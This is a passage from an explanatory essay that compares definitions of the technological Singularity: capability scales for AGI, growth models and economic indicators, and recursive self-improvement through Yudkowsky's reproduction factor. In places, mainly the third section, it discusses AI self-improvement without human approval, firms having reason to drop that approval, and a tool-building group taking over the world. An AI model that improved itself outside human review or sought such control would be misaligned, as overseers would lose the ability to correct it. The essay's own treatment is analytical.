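| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish (chess), AlphaFold (protein structures) |

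At the time, the only general systems on the scale were chatbots such as ChatGPT, which were at the Emerging level. A general system at the top level was called Artificial Superintelligence. It has to outperform all humans, but any margin is enough, so it is closer to Chalmers's AI+ than to his AI++.

The scheme handles the chess program well. It classes Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, so one can accept its skill at chess and still deny that it is a Singularity. Systems between narrow and general are harder to place. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe the Competent level as requiring median skill across "most tasks", which leaves open which tasks count. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they also criticised the two-way split between narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many kinds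 of task an agent has mastered.

Morris and colleagues also treated autonomy separately. In their scheme, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), autonomy describes how people and the system work together and is not required for any level of performance. A machine could therefore be better than every human at everything and still act only on request. That would be a Singularity by the first criterion, even though people would still make the decisions, as they do with augmentation, while the machine did the thinking. Vinge, however, did not expect such a machine to remain humankind's tool.

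### Scores on ten abilities

Others have tried to measure generality with the tests that psychologists use on people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide human cognition into ten broad abilities, following a standard theory from intelligence testing, and give each a tenth of the total score. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

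| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn from recent experience and retain what was learned. That combination would be medically unusual in a person.

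The scale was not built to detect superhuman minds. Each ability's score stops at 10, so a model that can do mathematics as well as an educated adult gets the same mathematics score as one that can answer questions no mathematician could. Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition concerns human-level AI, not "a superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people can do. A machine that scored 100% would be at about Chalmers's first level, or slightly above it.

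Google DeepMind published its own list of ten faculties in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, to find each system's percentile in each faculty. They describe three kinds of result: below the human median in at least one faculty, above the median in all ten, and at the 99th percentile in all ten. They illustrate these with invented systems and give no scores for real ones, partly because they think good tests are lacking for faculties such as attention and social cognition.

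If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share must be larger, but many capable people would still fall below the median in at least one. A machine in the second group would therefore have more even abilities than a typical person, though it would not necessarily be better than the best human at anything.

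The third group is closer to what Vinge meant, but a sample of a few thousand adults would probably include no chess champion and no great mathematician. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. They mention a stricter test, in which the system must match the sample's best score in every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. This kind of measurement is therefore least reliable at the top of the human range, which is where the first criterion applies.

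The old disagreement about sped-up minds continues in the way the two schemes score real systems. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it also depends on hardware and network connections. They still want evaluators to measure it.

### Famous conjectures and freelance jobs

Since GPT-5, AI has far surpassed educated adults in some parts of mathematics. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), by the mathematician Terence Tao, discusses a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable that refutes a long-standing conjecture in algebra in three or more dimensions. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Whether VP equals VNP is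 a question about which algebraic calculations are inherently hard, and it had been open since the late 1970s.

That same month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. This test gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but it still does worse than an ordinary professional on more than half of these projects.

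Puzzle scores do not show whether an AI is more capable than any human. ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 93.3% on its second test, ARC-AGI-2, but the same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as having "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, where a small change in wording can turn success into failure. A model that is very good on average can therefore still be hard to use, because people cannot easily tell where it will fail.

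*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces the unevenness to particular missing abilities, including updating one's knowledge and metacognition, which includes noticing one's own mistakes. The paper points out that competent adults can often compensate for their weaknesses. For example, a student who procrastinates may work twice as hard after a bad mark. An AI system that does not notice its poor results has no basis for compensating in this way.

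A project may also fail because of one weak step. Suppose a job has ten steps and all of them must go right. A system that does each step correctly 90% of the time will complete about 35% of such jobs. A system that is perfect at nine steps and succeeds at the tenth 40% of the time will complete 40%. Their overall scores are similar, but the second system has only one fault to fix. We cannot tell from the Remote Labor Index figure alone which system Fable 5.2 resembles more.

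Fable 5.2 may already be more capable than any one person across all the projects, even though it scored 41.3%. Each project had its own professional, and an architect who also had to do the animator's and the data analyst's projects would probably score far below that. But the model is behind the right professional for each project. Good's "any man however clever" can be read as either comparison, and the two readings lead to opposite conclusions on this test. Even a score of 100% would not settle the matter on the second reading, because it would show only that the model had matched the professionals.

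### Best field, average or worst field

How close GPT-5 comes to a well-educated adult depends heavily on how one combines its scores. It equals the adult in its best abilities, reaches a little over half the adult level on average, and scores zero in its worst ability.

Calling a mind superhuman because it beats humans in its best field is too lenient. Stockfish would pass, and so would a pocket calculator, which has been better than any human at long division for decades. Current AI also passes because of its ability in mathematics, so anyone who uses this rule cannot place the Singularity in the future.

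An average is more demanding, but it lets great strength in one field make up for weakness elsewhere. Suppose the best human in each of ten fields scores 100. A system that scores 300 in mathematics and 80 in the other nine fields averages 102, so it counts as superhuman despite being worse than the best human in nine of the ten fields. The result also depends on how one divides the fields. If geometry and algebra replaced mathematics as separate fields and the system scored 300 in both, the same system would average 120 over eleven fields.

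*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that ordinary averages hide the weak abilities that hold a system back. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, gives them too much weight. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean would be zero even if it had full marks for everything else.

That is close to judging by the worst field, which is what Good's "all" requires, taken literally. On this rule, current AI is clearly not superhuman. But the rule can also give absurd results. Hendrycks and colleagues' list of skills includes keeping a musical beat, so a machine that outthought every living scientist and strategist would fail if it could not clap in time, even though humanity's future hardly seems to depend on that skill.

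The natural remedy is to count only the fields that matter. Vinge's argument suggests which ones, since he expected the great change to come when superhuman minds drove progress. Scientific research, engineering and learning from experience would be on the list, but rhythm would not. However, this selects abilities by their consequences, so the list depends on which consequences someone cares about. Someone who thinks the Singularity is important because machines will design better machines will put programming near the top, while someone more worried about who will be in charge may put persuasion there. They could agree on all of a machine's test scores and still disagree about whether it was the kind of mind Vinge meant.

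## The second criterion: the speed of change

By this criterion, a technology is Singularity-level if it makes human life change fast enough, no matter who or what does the thinking. In the best-known version, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed".

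He argued that people use each generation of tools to build the next, so progress speeds up. He estimated that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or changes in basic technical approach, doubles every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would bring roughly a thousand times as much change as the twentieth. He thought most forecasters miss this acceleration because a short piece of a rising curve looks like a straight line, which they then extend.

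Kurzweil expected the pace of change to remain finite, and wrote that growth would look "essentially vertical" only to people with unenhanced brains. Someone whose thinking had sped up by the same amount might find the 2040s no more hectic than the 2000s. A speed criterion therefore needs a fixed observer, much as "smarter than human" needs a fixed human baseline.

### Why 2045

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines would then perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains together. He wrote that this state of computing "will not represent the Singularity" because it would not yet be "a profound expansion of our intelligence". By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. He set the Singularity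 in 2045 because a year's new machines would then be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

So he defined the Singularity by the pace of change but chose its date based on an amount. If the pace doubles every decade, change will be about 23 times as fast in 2045 as in 2000 and about 45 times as fast in 2055, which gives no reason to choose 2045 over another year.

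He also did not say why the amount should be a billion rather than a thousand or a million. On his forecast, the choice hardly affects the date. Computing per dollar would grow a billionfold in about thirteen years, so a threshold of a thousand would move the Singularity to about 2036 and a threshold of a million to about 2041. The best defence of an arbitrary threshold is probably that, if growth is fast enough, even very different thresholds give dates only a few years apart.

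The defence is weaker if growth is slower. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that computing per dollar had grown about 11,200-fold since 2005 and was doubling about every sixteen months. A billionfold increase takes thirty doublings, or forty years at that rate. Even if computers matched all human brains in the early 2030s, they would not reach his original threshold until the 2070s unless the doublings sped up or people spent far more than a trillion dollars a year.

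Kurzweil nevertheless kept the 2045 date, along with his forecast that an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, but he changed his definition of the Singularity. In the later book, it is the event in which we merge with AI by connecting our brains to computers and "augment ourselves with millions of times the computational power" that biology provided. He also called the word a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a change with our present intelligence, which is the idea of a prediction horizon. But he expected people to improve their minds quickly enough to adapt.

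Kurzweil's Singularity is thus augmentation taken very far, in which people still think and decide, but mostly in hardware. Because it differs from earlier augmentation only in degree, Kurzweil depends more heavily on a threshold to mark where it begins than Vinge, who could point to a new kind of mind.

It is also a threshold for hardware. Kurzweil accepted that enough computing power would not produce human-level ability without the right software. Alexander Chislenko had already made this objection in 1998, when he commented on Vinge's idea for Hanson. He wrote that if we can model a small insect's intelligence now, a million times more memory and speed will give us only "a lot of very fast insects".

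### Exponential growth and growth that blows up

Sandberg discusses a simple equation that shows what different kinds of acceleration imply:

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the level of technology, X′ is the speed at which it rises, and g is a constant. The exponent φ measures how much existing technology helps people make more of it. Doubling X multiplies X′ by 2^φ, which is about 1.4 when φ is 0.5, 2 when φ is 1, and 4 when φ is 2.

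Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.05 a year. When φ is 1, X grows exponentially and equals e^(0.05t) after t years. For other values of φ, the solution is

X = [1 − 0.05(φ − 1)t]^(−1/(φ − 1))

| φ | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 39 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 16 | 1,600 | Infinite |
| 2 | 2 | Infinite | – | – | – |

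When φ is above 1, the expression in square brackets reaches zero at a definite time, and X becomes infinite. This happens in year 40 if φ is 1.5 and in year 20 if φ is 2. Yet after ten years all four curves lie between 1.6 and 2, and current measures of technology aren't accurate enough to tell them apart easily.

An exponential curve has no special point, because it grows by the same percentage every year and any stretch looks like any other at a different scale. Kurzweil wrote of the "knee of the curve", where the trend becomes noticeable before it turns explosive, but the position of the knee depends on the graph's scale. In this example, making the vertical axis cover a range a hundred times larger moves the knee 92 years to the right.

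Kurzweil illustrated exponential growth with a lake where lily pads keep doubling. The owner sees them covering less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later they cover the whole lake, and the fish are dead. That moment matters only because the lake is a certain size. In a lake ten times larger, the lily pads would follow the same equation, but the fish would live for another three or four doublings.

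A threshold on an exponential curve has to come from something outside the curve, and a speed criterion could base it on human limits. For instance, the Singularity might begin when most skills go out of date before anyone can finish learning them. That would at least give a reason for the threshold, which a billionfold increase in computing does not.

Growth that blows up in finite time does have a special point, but only at the end. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) points out that the growth rate rises steadily all along a hyperbola, the curve in the table's last row. There is no date when slow growth turns into fast growth.

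One advantage of the final date is that it depends little on the choice of scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, because the Elo scale is a logarithm of those odds. But if a quantity blows up, passing every finite level by a certain date, its logarithm does too by the same date.

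However, a finite world cannot contain infinite technology, and Kurzweil agreed. In a 2003 discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he preferred the equation X′ = X log X, under which growth is faster than exponential but X is always finite. His own model reached a similar result by assuming that the resources for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate. Sandberg questions this assumption, because better technology would presumably provide more resources. With any such feedback, Kurzweil's model would also reach infinity in a finite time.

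Some measures can reach infinity without a Singularity occurring. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite once the system stops making them.

Most people who use these equations read the blow-up as a sign that growth must change its character before the final date. The date itself is unreliable. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that it can move substantially depending on which observation comes last. One earlier study put a singularity in output per person at 2005, three years before the 2008 financial crisis, and the 2024 paper treats the closeness of the dates as a coincidence.

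In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population estimates and found that the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth stopped following the curve around 1970.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes estimating the exponent directly and repeating the estimate as new data arrive. For example, if capability doubled and the speed of improvement rose 2.8 times, the exponent would be about 1.5. Claiming a singularity would require an exponent above 1 throughout some period, and evidence that physical limits such as power and memory were not holding growth back. This is a fair test for a trend towards a blow-up, but it requires choosing a scale for capability first.

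### Economies that speed up

Economists can measure the speed of change by growth in output. Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three modes of growth: hunting, with a doubling time of 224,000 years, farming, with 909 years, and industry, with 6.3 years. The growth rate is roughly steady within each mode, then rises more than a hundredfold in less time than the economy previously took to double. Sandberg notes that a hyperbola fitted the data worse.

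On this view, a Singularity is a change of growth mode. This threshold is less arbitrary than Kurzweil's because two such changes have already happened. But by this definition, farming and industry each brought about a Singularity while humans remained the most intelligent beings. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must add a condition besides speed.

Hanson thought the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear within a century and double output in days. If the next jump were as large as one of the last two, the doubling time would be between nine and sixteen days. However, two jumps are very little evidence, and his estimates were sensitive to the fit. In June of the same year, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) had put the current doubling time at 15 years and the next one between a month and four years. A doubling time of 6.3 years also means growth of nearly 12% a year,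 several times the world economy's current rate.

The early figures are also poor, because nobody recorded the output of hunter-gatherers. One modeller of long-run growth, commenting on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, wrote that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may add little to "hand-wavy verbal debate".

Other economists start from a mechanism instead of a historical pattern. In a 2017 paper on AI and growth, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of singularity:

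- In a Type I singularity, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment.
- In a Type II singularity, output becomes infinite in finite time.

In the equation above, any φ greater than 1 gives Type II, and no value gives Type I. In Ord's example of Type I behavior, something grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times as large, but it would never become infinite. Rising growth rates are therefore not enough to show that a blow-up is coming. Like an exponential, a Type I singularity has no special date, so it needs an outside threshold.

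Both types usually depend on machines replacing workers. People take about two decades to raise and train, but a factory can make more machines as soon as someone pays for them. If machines can do all the work, their output can be used to build more machines, which produce more output. But if even a few essential tasks still need people, those tasks can limit how fast output grows.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth if AI lets capital substitute for labour. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a Type II result in which data, output and automation reinforce one another, and the economy becomes fully automated on the way to the blow-up.

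Change this fast doesn't require a superhuman mind. Sandberg describes another of Hanson's models, in which machines become cheap enough to replace human workers. Output then doubles in months instead of years, even if technology improves no faster than before. An economy of artificial minds no cleverer than an average office worker could therefore be a Singularity by this criterion without meeting the first at all.

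### Nordhaus's tests and the figures for 2026

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether the economy already showed signs of such a change. He defined the singularity as a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. He thought the main question was how easily information could replace conventional inputs. He tested for trends that should appear as the boundary approached and concluded that it was not near. In the 2021 version of the paper, he estimated that growth of 20% a year, which would double the economy in under four years, was at least a century away.

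The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists six of his indicators and applies three of them, along with several of its own, to newer data. The table compares his results with the Lab's ratings of 1 July 2026.

| Expected near a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Failed | Left out: hard to measure |
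| Productivity growth rises | Failed: growth was slowing | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Rising, but over a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Failed | Left out: direction unclear |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Rising, but over a century away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Productivity growth missing from official figures rises | Failed | Left out: hard to measure |

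A commenter on *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, counted seven tests, five of which failed and two of which pointed to a date more than a hundred years away. Other commenters objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data. One of the failures may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but the Stanford researchers argue that each machine would eventually produce more and more, so the ratio of capital to output would fall.

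Six of the Lab's twelve indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The three that most closely measure speed, growth in output, output per hour and overall efficiency, were all neutral. The Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

The two strong results are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The researchers fitted a trend to each series up to 2019, then simulated what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. They rate a result strong if it lies in the top 5% of those simulations, and mild if it lies in the next 15%. A series can therefore be rated strong if it continued its old upward trend without accelerating, and the Lab describes both of these series as continuing such trends.

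Luck does not fully explain why six of the twelve indicators were in the top 20%. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, we would expect two or three. But they are not independent, since several measure the growing use of software and computers.

Earlier in the year, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported an expert's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering a "harvest phase", when earlier investment in a new technology brings returns. As of July, the Lab still found no break from recent levels. Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, so it can double without leaving its normal range.

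Two weeks after those ratings, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced their statement, which the Lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, helped to organise. The warning is compatible with the neutral ratings because it concerns what AI might do next, while the indicators measure its effects on the economy so far.

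### The quantity that is about to peak

Chislenko's main objection applies to almost every graph of acceleration. He wrote that people first plotted population, and when its growth slowed, they plotted energy use. When that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. He thought it natural that people "pay most attention to the parameters that are just about to peak", because those trends are the most exciting at the time. All of history then looks like preparation for an explosion in that one quantity. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

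If Chislenko is right, a steep curve is weak evidence of a Singularity, because observers choose the curve for its steepness. In 1960, they would have seen a similar curve in population and wrongly inferred a Singularity from it.

The best reply is that a new curve can continue the same process. In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve, and another replaces it when its progress slows. Computers went from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes to transistors, which will eventually be replaced too. Yet Kurzweil's measure, calculations per second per dollar, has kept rising since at least the 1880s. Chislenko expected people to lose interest in computing power soon after 1998, but they are more interested than ever, even though it has become thousands of times cheaper.

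This reply works only for someone who keeps to one measure. Calculations per dollar is the same measure for relays and transistors, but someone who moves from population to energy to computing has changed measures and needs to explain why one leads to the next. Sandberg reports one attempt, by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, who argued that population growth slowed because parents began to invest more in fewer children, so that skills and technology replaced population as the source of growth. That may be true, but a similar argument could probably explain away the flattening of any curve.

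Lists of milestones give the observer even more freedom. The management scientist Theodore Modis collected turning points from the whole history of the universe and fitted them with an S-curve that put the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, pointed out that the runaway trend would have produced five more milestones by then, and he had seen none. Kurzweil's supporters could answer that AI belongs on the list, and there is no agreed rule for deciding what counts as a milestone.

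World output is harder to cherry-pick because it covers everything people pay for and economists were measuring it long before anyone connected it with the Singularity. It also shows no recent acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that the long-run trend implies massive increases in growth over the coming century, but that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the trend. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* adds that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, so fifty slow years do not rule out another acceleration.

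## The third criterion: technology that improves itself without people

The third criterion places the Singularity at the point where a technology can produce a better version of itself without human work, and that version can do the same. In every economic acceleration so far, people invented the improvements. Farmers bred better crops, and engineers built better engines.

### Two senses of autonomy

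A machine can be autonomous in two senses. It can act without direction, which is what Vinge had in mind when he denied that Good's ultraintelligent machine would be anyone's "tool". It can also improve itself without human labour, regardless of who decides that it should.

A robot taxi that chooses its own passengers and routes has some autonomy of the first sort, but it will never design a better taxi. A research system that designed its successor only when asked, then waited for a committee to approve the design, would still be a tool, even though people did none of the engineering. I. J. Good hoped for roughly this kind of machine when he added that it should be docile.

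The third criterion concerns self-improvement, but the two kinds of autonomy affect each other. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time, the time each cycle of improvement takes, rapidly approaches zero. If the committee needs a week to approve each successor, the generation time cannot fall below a week. Requiring human approval for every step therefore rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to drop that requirement.

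### Horizon and Transcend

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge, Yudkowsky wrote that "runaway positive feedback defines the Singularity". He divided this self-improvement into two stages. In the slow stage, which he called Horizon, technology produces somewhat better minds, which produce better technology. He thought this could last a generation. The fast stage, Transcend, begins when those minds write a "seed AI", a program that can rewrite itself. The feedback then runs entirely inside the machine, and he thought it might finish in a fraction of a second.

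He added that the seed could be far less intelligent than a human, which separates this criterion from the first. Chalmers agreed that a system well below human level could in principle start improving itself, though he thought it was not obvious that any such system would be able to.

In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, Yudkowsky (1998) tried to work out when an AI's self-improvement would sustain itself. He related the AI's intelligence to its power (the computing available to it) and its efficiency (how much intelligence it gets from that power). A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent still. At what he called the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence leads to another large enough to keep the process going. Before that point, the gains shrink and the AI stops improving.

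He expected it to get stuck on architecture, because a program that can tune its existing routines may not understand its overall design well enough to write new ones. He cited EURISKO as a precedent, an early program by Douglas Lenat that could not program new domains for itself.

Yudkowsky required superintelligence as well as feedback. If self-improvement died out before reaching a level "unimaginably far above human intelligence", he called the result an Inflexion Point, not a Singularity. Without some such condition, a program that rewrote itself briefly and ended up slightly better might count as a Singularity.

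### How many improvements each improvement triggers

A better-defined version of the threshold comes from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, the reproduction factor *k* is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another atom. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) applied the idea to self-improving AI, where *k* is the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers.

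Suppose *k* is 0.9 and all improvements are the same size. One improvement triggers 0.9 more on average, which trigger 0.81 more, and so on. The total, including the first, is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

If *k* is 0.5, the total is 2, and if *k* is 0.99, it is 100. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the process continues until something else stops it.

The third criterion's threshold is the point at which this sum stops being finite, so nobody has to choose it. Kurzweil, by contrast, chose a billionfold increase in computing as his threshold and could have picked a millionfold instead.

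The physicist Enrico Fermi crossed that point in Chicago on 2 December 1942. His pile reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before he shut it down. At a *k* of 0.9994, the count would have risen and then levelled off.

However, *k* alone does not determine speed. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that about 0.6% of the neutrons in the pile came out late, after other atoms had decayed. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. An AI with the same *k* that took a year per generation would need more than a thousand years to double its rate of improvement.

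Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Hanson the view that human civilisation already has a *k* slightly above 1, since its discoveries lead to more discoveries and the economy keeps growing. On that view, we have already passed the threshold if we count human inventions, so the third criterion has to require a *k* of at least 1 from the improvements that machines make without people. Without the late neutrons, the *k* of Fermi's pile was only 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. An AI industry might similarly sustain itself only because of slow contributions from people outside the fast loop.

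Yudkowsky sketched three possible outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, so AIs that work on AI soon run out of worthwhile gains.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AIs gradually take over more of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up over time.
- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 even for quick improvements, such as rewriting software or getting access to more servers, which do not have to wait for a new chip factory.

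The explosion clearly meets the third criterion. The combustion may or may not, depending on how much of the work people still do.

The main weakness of *k* is that using it means treating improvements as interchangeable, as neutrons are. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, an AI can't keep repeating the same improvement on the same line of code, so it has to invent a new one each time. Its *k* might be 1.2 one month and 0.8 the next. Fermi could calculate which layer of uranium would make his pile critical, but AI researchers have no such calculation and might recognise the threshold only after crossing it.

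### Automating nine-tenths of the work

Automating most of AI research may speed it up far less than automating all of it would. Thorstad (2024) makes this argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, crediting it to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and an AI learns to do some of the work instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace.

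| Share of work automated | Days left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20 | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 100% | 0 | No limit from human work |

If AI automates 90% of research, the work can go at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes, because people still have to do the other 10%. Automating another 9% raises the limit to a hundred times, and automating the last 1% removes it.

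A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year. That might well be a Singularity by the second criterion, but it is augmentation by the third, because people still do an essential part of the work and their pace limits everything else.

The tenfold increase already includes the time that automation frees for researchers. If ten researchers each used to spend a tenth of their time on the tasks that only people can do, they could now spend all of it on those tasks and complete ten times as many projects. The increase could be larger, because extra machine work can sometimes replace scarce human work. If a researcher used to spend a day choosing the best of five experiments, an AI could run all five instead. This would raise the automated share, though the laboratory would need enough computers for the extra experiments.

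The computers may then become the slow part. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mining, factories and large amounts of energy, and that it is implausible for all of these to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Yudkowsky made a similar point about molecular manufacturing in another 2008 post, where he noted that a machine might make 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive computer chip.

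### A method that can be extended

A machine must also be open to further improvement. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. In his argument for an intelligence explosion, he assumes that the first human-level AI will come from an extendible method, or from a method that soon leads to one.

Not every method of creating human-level intelligence is extendible. Biological reproduction is not, because, as Chalmers notes, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, since past a certain point a better copy is only more accurate. He thought machine learning and artificial evolution were more promising, because people could improve the learning algorithm or run the evolutionary process for longer.

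Making things without people is not enough to meet this criterion. A molecular factory might copy itself for centuries without human help and without improving. Hall (2007) draws a similar distinction for minds. If people can build an AI that equals them, the AI should be able to build another equal, but that does not mean either can improve without limit. A sped-up copy of a human researcher might find a method that can be extended, but self-improvement would then depend on that method.

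The loop must also not weaken from one generation to the next. Chalmers's argument relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%.

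The ability an AI improves in itself may not be the one people care about. Better programmers can write better programming systems, but those systems' scientific ability would also improve rapidly only if it were closely linked to programming ability. An AI could therefore meet the third criterion in programming while remaining mediocre at chemistry.

### Compilers and the mouse

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objected that computers have been helping to improve later computers for decades, since engineers wrote the first compilers (programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions) and the first circuit-design software. He accepted that this might speed up growth for a time, but he argued that physical limits make all such growth level off in an S-curve, and he saw nothing singular in the process.

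Szabo was right that the loop has no clear beginning. Compilers automated work that people used to do by hand, and later tools automated more, but people still wrote the next compiler. Yudkowsky gave the example of a compiler that optimises its own code and becomes 50% faster. It can do this only once, because running faster does not make it better at finding optimisations. Szabo's examples therefore fall short of the third criterion, though each reduced the share of work left to people. Physical limits guarantee that growth will eventually stop, but it could stop far above the human level.

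In 2008 Hanson gave a more detailed example, an imagined company called UberTool. Its staff would improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and get so far ahead that they could "take over the world". He thought Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, had come closer to this than anyone else he knew of.

Engelbart's 1962 paper *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he spent years leading a team that worked on this. In 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. The team had foresight, skill and an invention unusually well suited to improving itself. Hanson asked what odds anyone should have given the team of taking over the world. It did not do so, and Engelbart had never suggested that it would.

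Yudkowsky replied that the team's tools helped with too little of the work. A word processor makes it easier than a typewriter to move paragraphs around, but the writer still has to decide what to say. If Engelbart expected a 20% improvement and overestimated the typewriter's share of the labour by a factor of ten, the real improvement would be only 2%. The team also depended on other people's inventions. If a group creates 1% of the technical progress it uses, making its members 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%.

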